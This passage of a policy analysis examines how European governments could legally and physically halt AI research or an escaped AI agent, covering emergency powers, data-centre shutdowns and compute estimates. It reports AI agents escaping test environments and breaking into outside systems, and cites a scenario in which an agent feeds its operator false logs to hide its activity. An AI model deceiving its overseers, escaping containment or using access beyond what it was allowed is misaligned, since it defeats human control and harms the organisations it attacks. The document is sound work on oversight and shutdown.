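The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, would have the final say. In 1972 it held that the original version of Article 122 gave the Council wide discretion. More recent cases have challenged how the Council uses it. In 2024 Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether the article was a valid basis for a levy on energy companies, according to the Court of Justice's *Sprawa C-358/24* (2024), the Polish text of the official notice. In August 2025 the European Parliament sued to annul SAFE, a €150 billion programme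 of defence loans, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). The Commission insisted that Article 122 was "the sole and appropriate legal basis" for the loans, Eunews reported.

A company could challenge an AI order too, and ask the judges to suspend it until they decide the case. The company would have to rely on the treaties or on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property, business and scientific research. A conflict with ordinary legislation such as the AI Act wouldn't be enough, because an Article 122 measure has the same legal rank.

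As in Britain, a short halt during a visible attack would be easier to defend than a long ban on research that had not yet caused harm. But even an unlawful ban might stay in force for a year or more before the Court ruled.

The other emergency clauses in the treaties would be of little use. Besides Article 122, *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* lists only clauses on movements of capital, sudden migration and state aid. Under Article 222, the solidarity clause, the EU and its members help a country after a terrorist attack or disaster. But that country must ask first, and the clause doesn't let the EU give orders to companies.

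### Could the EU use the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act?

The EU's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) is designed to keep goods, services and workers moving during a crisis. It was a response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when member states closed borders and restricted exports of medical equipment. The Act has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*.

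If the Commission proposes it, the Council can activate an "emergency mode" for up to six months at a time and list goods and services essential for responding to the crisis. An AI cyberattack might justify this if it severely disrupted trade, since the Act's preamble mentions large-scale cyberattacks as a possible cause of a crisis.

But emergency mode doesn't let the Commission shut down a laboratory or data centre. The Act excludes semiconductors and electricity, and it mainly helps the Commission deal with shortages. The Commission can demand information about stocks and production, for example, but may give a company up to 20 working days to answer. The original proposal would also have let it force companies to prioritise certain orders, but lawmakers removed that power, as *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* explains.

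The Act could make a national stop order harder to impose. During emergency mode, a member state may not restrict cross-border services in a way that causes shortages of services on the Council's list. If the list included cloud computing and France closed a data centre that German hospitals relied on, the Commission could object that France had broken the Act. France could reply that the Act leaves national security to the member states.

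### Why member states control the police and national security

The EU has only the powers its members have given it by treaty, and these have never included general responsibility for public order. Governments answer to their own parliaments and courts for the use of force, and they are reluctant to share secret intelligence. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union therefore requires the EU to respect their role in maintaining law and order. It adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

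Citing national security doesn't automatically exempt a government from EU law. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law applied to French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for the authorities, because those laws imposed duties on private companies. A French order to Mistral would probably also have to respect EU rules on trade in services, though these allow restrictions for public security.

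Article 4(2) doesn't prevent the Council from adopting an economic measure that also improves security, as it did with the Russian assets. But if Mistral ignored an EU ban, French officials would have to enter the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel and cut the power. If they refused, the Commission could take France to court, though the case could last years.

### France

France has several emergency powers that could stop AI research.

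| Power | Who signs | Whom it binds | How fast it acts and how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General police power | Prime minister | Anyone in France | Within hours, for as long as necessary |
| State of emergency | President, after a cabinet meeting | People and places that the authorities consider a threat | The same day, for 12 days unless Parliament extends it |
| National requisition | President, after a cabinet meeting | People, companies and property that the state needs | Potentially the same day |
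| Local requisition | Prefect, the state's representative in a department | People and property in that department | Within hours, until the threat to public order ends |
| Orders to operators of vital importance | Prime minister | Organisations on a confidential list | Potentially within hours, during a major cyber crisis |

The French prime minister's general police power is probably the most useful. On 16 March 2020, Édouard Philippe signed a decree confining almost everyone in France to their homes because of Covid-19. It took effect at noon the next day, and Parliament didn't pass a special emergency law until a week later. A similar decree could forbid certain AI experiments throughout France and order data centres to switch off the machines running them.

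French judges give the government more freedom in exceptional circumstances, but they still check what it does. In May 2024, during riots in the French territory of New Caledonia, the prime minister blocked the social network TikTok there. An urgent court application failed to lift the block, which lasted two weeks. In April 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the block had been unlawful because it was total, had no fixed end, and was not limited to the time needed to find a less drastic alternative. An AI stop order would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had an end date and explained why a narrower measure wouldn't work. But even an order that judges later found unlawful could stop research for weeks.

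A state of emergency is less suitable. Under the 1955 law that governs it, the interior minister can put people under house arrest, and prefects can close meeting places and order searches without a judge's warrant. The law gives no general power to suspend a company's work, and a researcher under house arrest could still work on a laptop. Searches might help officials find out what a laboratory was running. Officials can copy data from its computers but need a judge's permission to use it.

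Requisition allows the state to take over property or make people work. In October 2022, French prefects used it to make striking fuel depot workers return to work. In an AI emergency, the prefect of Essonne, south of Paris, could order technicians at Bruyères-le-Châtel to shut down Mistral's cluster. The national government could also take over the cluster and keep it off. Since a 2023 reform, the national government's requisition power has covered foreseeable threats to the population as well as present ones, so ministers wouldn't have to wait for an attack. The state would have to compensate the owners.

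France has about 300 operators of vital importance, which run essential services such as electricity and telecoms. Under rules from 2013, which France has been revising to match newer EU directives, the prime minister can order these operators to take security measures in a major cyber crisis. The prime minister might be able to use this power to disconnect a data centre from the network, but the list of operators is confidential, so it is unclear whether any of them run AI chips. French law also lets state services remotely enter a computer system that is the source of a serious cyberattack to neutralise the attack's effects. That could help against an escaped AI agent, but it wouldn't apply to an experiment that hadn't led to an attack.

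The French president's broadest power, under Article 16 of the constitution, is to take whatever measures the circumstances require. It applies only when a serious and immediate threat has interrupted the normal working of the country's institutions. Only Charles de Gaulle has used it, after an attempted military coup in 1961.

The government could order Mistral's staff in Paris and the operators of the data centre to stop on the same day. The company could ask an administrative judge to protect its basic freedoms, and the judge would normally have 48 hours to decide.

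### Ireland and Germany

Ireland would probably need a new law. Its constitution allows emergency laws that override most constitutional rights, but only in time of war or armed rebellion, so an AI accident wouldn't normally qualify. Parliament can pass a new law quickly. On the night of 6 February 2013, the government introduced a bill to liquidate a nationalised bank, both houses passed it, and the president signed it the next morning. An AI law passed this way could bind any person or company in Ireland, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices and the operators of Dublin's large data centres, though those two offices probably do little frontier research.

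Germany's 16 federal states are mainly responsible for the police. Local authorities and police officers can order whoever is causing a danger, or whoever controls the property it comes from, to stop immediately. An officer can give the order orally, and an objection doesn't suspend an urgent police order. But the danger must be specific, so a general fear about AI progress wouldn't be enough. The constitution also strongly protects research, which the authorities can restrict only to protect another constitutional interest, such as human life. The federal government can give instructions to state police forces only in serious emergencies, such as a threat to the democratic order or a disaster affecting several states. Stopping work at both the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg would therefore normally require orders from authorities in two states.

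### A laboratory in Paris and a data centre in Sweden

Suppose that in 2027 Mistral's researchers in Paris are using AI agents to run experiments on the company's new machines in Borlänge, Sweden. Some of the agents escape and start attacking banks, and the French government wants all similar experiments to stop.

France could begin alone. A decree from the prime minister would bind both the researchers and Mistral, so it could require the company to cancel its computing jobs in Sweden. No other government would need to agree if Mistral obeyed and still controlled the machines.

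If Mistral refused or had lost control, someone in Borlänge would have to cut the power, and only the Swedish authorities could order that. Swedish ministers are not allowed to tell a public agency how to use its powers against a particular company, so even a willing government might have to wait for the police or another agency to decide.

A criminal investigation might provide another route. EU rules let a court in one member state have property frozen in another, and Sweden would have 48 hours to decide on an urgent request and another 48 to carry it out. But these rules cover only property that a court might later confiscate, which could include machines used for a crime but not a cluster running lawful research.

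The Council could instead use Article 122 to stop such experiments throughout the EU. At least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population would have to agree. France and Sweden wouldn't have to be among them, but both would have to enforce the decision. The number of governments needed is therefore one if Mistral cooperates, two if it doesn't, and at least 15 for an EU-wide order.

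The EU order would probably come too late to be the first response. Even the Russian assets regulation, which EU governments considered urgent, took more than a week. France and Sweden would have to stop the machines first. The Council could then prevent Mistral from moving the experiments to Finland or Portugal.

None of these orders would apply to a data centre in Norway, Iceland or Switzerland. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is marked as relevant to the European Economic Area, so Norway and Iceland may adopt it, but it contains no power to halt research. The Russian assets regulation has no such marking and applies only in the EU's member states. Norway, Iceland and Switzerland have copied most of the EU's sanctions against Russia, and they might copy an AI stop order too. But each would decide for itself, and a company could keep using chips there in the meantime.

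## How much automated AI research would a European stop order halt?

A stop order covering the EU and the UK would probably cut the combined research output of six leading Western AI companies by 3% to 16% while it lasted. Mistral would lose nearly all its output, Google DeepMind a substantial part, and OpenAI and Anthropic only a little. If the AI chips in the EU and the UK stayed off permanently, growth in computing power elsewhere would make up for the loss in about three weeks.

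These are rough estimates, and they assume that 28 countries act together and that officials can find the right machines and switch them off.

### Finding the machines and the people who run them

No European government publishes a list of the AI chips on its territory. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help a little. The data centres it covers would have to report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to Parallel Parliament. The AI minister told MPs that operators would have to give regulators their names, addresses and other details (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026). EU law already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year.

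Officials with a data centre's address know which building to visit, but not who rents the chips inside or how they are being used. A large training run is fairly hard to hide because it needs so much electricity, but automated research can be much smaller. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each agent trained its models on a single chip, which nobody outside a data centre could tell from thousands of others. To stop work on this scale, a government would have to rely on the company to obey the order.

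Officials must also serve the order on someone who can carry it out. At Sines in Portugal, for example, they could serve it on any of three companies. Microsoft rents the chips and could cancel particular jobs within minutes. Nscale owns the chips and could turn off particular servers. Start Campus controls the building and could cut the power to a whole hall, but it probably doesn't know which servers are doing research.

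The order would do the least damage if it went first to the company that controls the software. In Europe that company is often American, and the engineers who can cancel its jobs may be in California. Police are more likely to be able to reach the data centre's technicians, who can switch off a lot of equipment but can't easily stop one customer's jobs without stopping another's.

### Sparing the hospitals and banks

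Many data centres serve several customers. If each has its own racks of servers, the operator can switch off one customer's circuits and leave the rest running. Large AI clusters usually have their own racks, which makes them easier to isolate. In an ordinary public cloud, software divides the same machines among many customers, and only the cloud company knows whose work is running where.

A mistake in planning a shutdown could do serious harm by interrupting public services. In a June 2026 Commons debate published by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah said that Amazon and Microsoft had 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and that long contracts tied the NHS and the tax authority to them. She had been asking ministers for seven years how much the government depended on the two companies, and found that it doesn't keep track. Officials might therefore not know which services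 a shutdown would interrupt.

Synnovis runs laboratory services shared by London hospitals. When this shared system failed, blood transfusions in the city stopped and thousands of patients were affected, as a minister recalled in another debate published by Westminster Brief.

### Why cutting the grid connection might not work

Disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid may not stop it right away, because engineers design these buildings to survive power cuts. Batteries keep the servers running for several minutes while diesel generators start. The generators can then run until their fuel is gone, often for a day or more and longer if tankers keep arriving, so a 48-hour research run might finish before the fuel runs out.

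*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, so an order to the electricity company would not be enough. Someone inside the building would have to stop the generators or open the circuit breakers that feed the chips. For that, officials would need the operator's technicians or their own engineers who understood the site.

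This problem could get worse as more sites generate their own power, which Britain's Data Centre Covenant allows for some projects. A site with its own gas turbines would keep running if the grid operator cut it off.

### What the Brown University paper found

In a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab that covers only the United States, Colgan and colleagues examine whether authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so fast enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

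Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the most costly and the least precise.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
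| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force others to cut its internet connections | Network companies | Officials miss one of the connections |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | The electricity company or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI moves to chips abroad |

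In the main example, a medium-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't switch the agent off because it controls neither the adapted version nor the machines running it.

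A power cut could be useful here because the agent is only moderately capable and officials can identify the hardware. Colgan and colleagues warn that it probably wouldn't work against an agent that could move to other machines before officials could detect it and issue an order.

The physical obstacles would be much the same in Europe as in the United States, but the legal ones would be smaller. Britain could order a shutdown the same day through emergency regulations, and France could do so by decree, with judges reviewing the order afterwards. However, the risk of work moving abroad is greater for Europe, because at least 95% of the world's AI compute is outside the EU and the UK, compared with about a quarter outside the United States.

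Stopping research should also be easier than stopping a runaway agent, as long as the laboratory still controls its own systems and can use its own software to obey the order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies were developing ways to detect suspicious agents, stop them and shut down the resources they use, because a powerful AI system runs on many machines and has no single off switch. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

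A bill in the US Congress takes a similar approach. It would have a company disable or slow down its own systems instead of relying on a physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Colgan and colleagues criticise existing proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. Alex Sobel's proposed last-resort power for the UK is a partial exception, since it would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. However, a shutdown under that power would affect only machines in the UK.

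### How quickly would the world replace Europe's chips?

If the authorities overcame all these obstacles and permanently switched off every AI chip in the EU and the UK, the size of the setback would depend on how much of the world's compute those chips provide and how fast the world's total is growing.

If the EU and the UK have a share *s* of the world's AI compute, and the total doubles every *T* months, the world needs this many months to get back to where it was:

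*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

With a share of 5%, growing from the remaining 95% back to 100% takes log₂(100/95), or 0.074, of a doubling. If one doubling takes nine months, that is 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. This rate covers only new chips, but the computing power of all chips in use should grow at a similar rate after several years of fast growth, because most of those chips are recent. The two rates can still differ, since old chips wear out and new ones may wait for a building and power.

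The growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI had earlier calculated a doubling time of seven months from sales since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

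The table shows the delay for several combinations. The first three shares cover the likely range for the EU and the UK. The last is Europe 2031's forecast for the whole continent in 2028.

| Share of world compute lost | Doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 days | 8 days | 11 days |
| 3% | 9 days | 12 days | 16 days |
| 5% | 16 days | 20 days | 27 days |
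| 8% | 26 days | 33 days | 44 days |

The delay is short because the world is adding AI chips quickly. A stock of 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, doubling every nine months, would grow by an average of about 66,000 a day during 2026. Google's data centre at Waltham Cross, with 124,000, would equal less than two days of that growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had also grown quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

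A temporary order would prevent much less computing. Switching off 5% of the world's AI compute for 30 days, the longest that one set of British emergency regulations can last, would prevent as much AI computing as the whole world does in a day and a half.

The effect on research could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest, because companies also use their chips to serve customers. For example, a company might have 5% of its chips in Europe and use half of all its chips for research. If the European chips were used only for research and the company didn't replace them, it would lose 10% of its research compute. If it switched enough chips elsewhere from serving customers to research, it would lose some revenue but no research compute.

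### Adding the researchers

A stop order could also make researchers in Europe stop work. Economists often combine equipment and labour in a simple formula called a Cobb–Douglas production function, which for AI research would be:

research output = compute^*a* × staff^(1 − *a*)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly output depends on compute. If *a* is 0.5, compute and staff matter equally. If it is 0.9, perhaps because agents do most of the work, compute matters far more than staff.

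Suppose, for illustration, that the order removed 5% of the compute and 15% of the staff. With *a* at 0.5, output would fall by about 10% (0.95^0.5 × 0.85^0.5 ≈ 0.90). With *a* at 0.9, it would fall by about 6%.

A better estimate is that about 17% of staff are in the EU and the UK. Google DeepMind probably has around 1,500 of its 6,000 staff in London. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have about 590 of their 7,700 researchers in the EU and the UK, based on the midpoint of each range. Adding Mistral's 300 scientists brings the total to 2,390 out of 14,000. The low and high ends of the ranges give 10% and 26%.

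This percentage is uncertain partly because the DeepMind numbers include staff who aren't researchers, and some of Mistral's scientists may work outside the EU. The percentage also leaves out xAI and the Chinese laboratories, so the European share of the world's frontier researchers must be lower.

| Case | Compute lost | Staff lost | Fall in output if *a* = 0.5 | Fall in output if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
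| Illustration | 5% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| Best estimate of staff | 5% | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| Low | 2% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| High | 5% | 26% | 16% | 7% |

At a fall of 11%, a 30-day order would cost the six companies about three days of their combined research.

Nobody has measured *a*, but automation is probably raising it. If agents eventually did all the work, *a* would be 1 and losing staff wouldn't affect output, which would fall by 5%, the same as compute.

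### What the model leaves out

The model probably overstates the loss in the first days. Agents can keep running after researchers stop work, and colleagues in California can take over many of the experiments. A company could also move chips from its least promising work to more important projects.

The formula could understate the effect of a longer interruption because it assumes that more compute can always make up for missing people. A training run may depend on something that only a few engineers understand, such as the components that OpenAI has promised its London team.

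The model also counts all researchers as equally important to frontier AI, although many at Microsoft in Cambridge work on other subjects and many at Anthropic in London work on safety.

Finally, adding the companies together hides the competition between them. The date of the next big advance depends mostly on the leading laboratories, so stopping a company that is behind might not delay that advance at all.

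### Which companies would lose most?

The same formula gives a rough estimate for each company. The staff percentages are the midpoints of the earlier estimates, but the compute percentages are mostly assumptions.

| Company | Staff lost | Compute lost | Fall in output if *a* = 0.5 | Fall in output if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
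| Google DeepMind | 25% | 5% | 16% | 7% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Meta | 7% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The 5% estimate for Google is Waltham Cross's share of the company's AI compute. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Google had a fifth of their compute, it had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and Waltham Cross would be about 5% of that. Google has probably added many chips since then, which would lower the percentage, but counting its chips at Eemshaven in the Netherlands would raise it.

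The 2% figure for the other American companies is the low end of the estimated EU and UK share of world compute. Their largest known sites are all in the United States, so the true figure for research could be close to zero.

A stop order would leave Mistral with little computing power, because its main cluster and its planned Swedish data centre are both inside the EU. Any staff outside the EU and the UK could rent chips there and continue on a small scale, and anyone could keep working with the published weights of Large 4. But Mistral has so little compute by American standards that its closure would hardly affect the world total.

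A European stop order in late 2026 would have its largest effect on frontier research at Google DeepMind, which would lose more researchers than all the other companies combined. A British order alone would stop its London staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's two main competitors, have the strongest public models and would lose very little from a European stop order. The order might therefore delay Gemini but not the most capable models, and it could widen the two companies' lead over Google.

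An order from a company's home government can do far more. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because an American order had barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on its own staff, according to Startup Coalition's *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*. The order restricted access and didn't ban research, but it applied directly to the parent company and its main data centres.

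### Is a national shutdown worth having?

Lloyd reports that the Cabinet Office objected to the British last-resort power on the grounds that the UK can't simply turn AI off, and these estimates support that objection. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, similarly thinks a switch controlled by one country would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the whole infrastructure took part. A British shutdown would do little to stop an American laboratory from creating a dangerous model.

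Supporters of the power mainly worry about a different emergency. Kelly reported that Lord Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage essential infrastructure. In a statement published in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel said that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable". ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the proposal.

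The power would be most useful if a dangerous agent were running in a British data centre and hadn't copied itself elsewhere. Switching off the right machines would then end the attack, even if every American laboratory carried on. Such an agent is a realistic possibility. According to Kelly, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

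Closing British data centres wouldn't stop an agent attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Texas, and could shut down computers that the hospitals needed to defend themselves. If the agent had spread to several countries, a British shutdown would remove only the copies in Britain.

The location of the world's AI chips gives a crude idea of how often the power would help. If an escaped agent were equally likely to be on any of them, there would be a 2% to 5% chance that it was in the EU or the UK, and a lower chance that it was in the UK. The chance is probably higher for an attack on Britain, because British organisations run many of their own agents on nearby machines, but most dangerous agents would still be elsewhere.

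A European stop order would barely slow AI research worldwide, but the power to issue one seems worthwhile for local emergencies, even if it is rarely needed. The main benefit would be the preparation it required, since data centre staff could practise isolating one customer without cutting off a hospital. That preparation would cost much less than a botched shutdown.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Kelly that the power would be a necessary safeguard but would solve only half the problem. He also wants Britain to depend less on foreign technology companies. A British order could then cover more of the machines Britain relies on, but the American laboratories would still do their research outside Britain.

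Sobel doesn't think a domestic switch is enough either, and called for international action in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also said countries must urgently agree to keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

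## Can Europe affect AI research outside its territory?

Europe can affect AI research elsewhere, but mostly slowly and indirectly. The EU can restrict an American company's sales in Europe, and the Netherlands can withhold the machines that print advanced chips. Neither measure would shut down a computing cluster in Texas. A European government would need the cooperation of the company or the American government to do that within hours.

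| Route | Who would act | How fast it could work | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the European market | European Commission | Months | Research on models that a company keeps away from the EU |
| Orders to companies and people in Europe | National governments and courts | Hours or days | A parent company that refuses |
| Supply of chipmaking machines | Dutch government | Weeks or months for servicing, a year or more for new machines | Chips already in data centres |
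| Agreement with the United States | American government | Hours, if it is willing | Research in China and other countries |

### Whom does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act mainly regulates products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

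Developers of the largest models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of losing control of a model. These duties apply once training uses 10²⁵ calculations, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land. Mistral's Large 4 probably passed it, and so would any leading American model.

The Act excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

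The European Commission describes the second exclusion in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its *Scope and objectives* states that research and development before release are not subject to the Act. But the Commission told Tech Policy Press that a developer's duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Both statements could be true of a model that eventually goes on sale, since its developer would have to show that it had managed the risks during training, but they leave a gap for a model that is never sold.

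### Does the Act cover a model used only inside a laboratory?

This gap matters for automated AI research because a laboratory may run its research agents on a model it hasn't released. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act probably covers many such models, but accepts that the question is open.

Suppose a Californian company runs research agents in Texas on an unreleased model and sends their results to its staff in Paris, who use them in further experiments. The staff would be using the system's output in the EU, so on Pistillo's reading the Act could apply even though the model and the chips were in America. If the Paris staff used the agents directly, the company could also count as an AI user located in the EU.

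The main objection is that the Act covers a system once a company puts it into service, even for its own use in the EU, but covers a general-purpose model only once it is on the market. Pistillo replies that a model needs tools, software and access to a company's code before it can do research, so the company has to build it into a larger system. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer puts such a system into service.

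The exclusion for scientific research might not help the company much either. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which separates it from product development. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be training a small model to study deception. Work that makes chips more efficient or improves the training of commercial models would be product development. That would probably include AlphaEvolve's faster kernels for Gemini. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science, such as CERN's particle collider, is enormous.

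Even if the courts accepted Pistillo's argument, a company could avoid the Act by keeping the unreleased model and its results away from staff in the EU. This would cause little disruption for most American laboratories, since their main European research offices are in London and Zurich, both outside the EU.

### What can the Commission do to a developer?

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model and its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

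A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

None of these powers allows Europe to order a developer to stop research. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could still use it to run experiments in Texas. It would lose its European revenue, but it would need fewer chips to serve customers and could use some of the freed chips for research, so a ban on sales might speed up the research in the short term.

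Regulators could have more effect by demanding that a company reduce a risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that they might require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it had fixed a safety problem. That would change how the company ran its experiments, although only the company could impose the restriction.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

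The first test of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had broken into any organisations in the EU.

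The companies' best defence is that the agents escaped during tests, before any release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act focuses on products entering the market. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research.

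A court could reasonably find that the exception for real-world testing applies or that it doesn't. The agents attacked real computers, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and these companies had meant to keep their agents contained.

The Commission already seems to think that some duties apply. According to Soares, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

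This route is too slow for an emergency. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and five months later the Commission had not opened a formal case.

### What would the EU's highest court allow?

A developer could also argue that the EU has no authority over research in another country. The Court of Justice has not decided an AI case on this point, but two earlier judgments suggest how it might reason.

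In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel, the American chipmaker, €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position, partly through deals with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over chips it sold to a Chinese company for delivery in China.

In 2017 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if the company carries out that conduct in the EU, for example by selling there, or if the conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A probable effect is enough. The court also considered Intel's strategy as a whole, so that a company couldn't escape by splitting its conduct into small deals. (Intel later got the original fine annulled for other reasons.)

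An AI agent attacking European banks from Texas would easily pass the effects test. Research that might produce a dangerous model in a year would be less likely to pass, because its effect in Europe would be neither immediate nor certain.

The second judgment was *Google v CNIL* in 2019. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had ordered Google to remove certain search results about individuals from its sites worldwide. Google removed them only from its European sites, and the CNIL fined it €100,000. The Court of Justice held that EU law required removal across the EU but not worldwide, because nothing in the legislation showed that lawmakers had chosen a worldwide rule. The Court didn't forbid worldwide rules, and it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

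EU lawmakers could therefore probably regulate some research abroad if they said so clearly. The AI Act clearly applies to foreign developers, but it ties their duties to the EU market. A worldwide ban on certain experiments, whether in a new law or in an emergency measure under Article 122, would need equally clear wording and a strong link to harm in Europe.

### Can Europe give orders to a parent company?

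Within hours, a government could order a European subsidiary to cancel its computing jobs abroad. But the subsidiary's directors have no authority over the parent company, which could cut off the subsidiary's access to its systems within minutes.

EU competition law partly overcomes this problem by treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single business. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a Spanish company could seek damages from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for a price-fixing cartel that the parent had joined. This makes it easier to collect money in Europe for what a parent did elsewhere, but it doesn't give the subsidiary's directors control over the parent's data centres.

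Legislators can also claim authority over the parent company directly if they write the law clearly enough. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly lets ministers give some surveillance-related orders to companies abroad. In early 2025 the government reportedly used it to demand access to Apple users' encrypted backups, including those of people outside Britain. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers in response, and American officials objected to the demand. That August the American director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop it, but the British government later reportedly issued a new order limited to British users.

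The Apple dispute suggests that explicit wording could solve the legal problem in the KBR case, where the Supreme Court found no sign that Parliament had meant the law to apply to a foreign parent company. But Apple could offer less in Britain instead of changing its systems worldwide, and the US government supported it.

Pressure on an individual can work if that person controls the company. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. A month later, Dubai-based Telegram said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. The arrest probably contributed to this decision, though Telegram didn't say so.

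AI companies offer fewer opportunities of this kind. Demis Hassabis lives in London but no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, and most staff in the London offices of American laboratories can't tell headquarters what to do. Arresting them for a decision made in California would be unfair and probably unlawful. Durov's arrest also followed a months-long criminal investigation, whereas automated AI research is not normally a crime.

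### Could ASML slow AI research worldwide?

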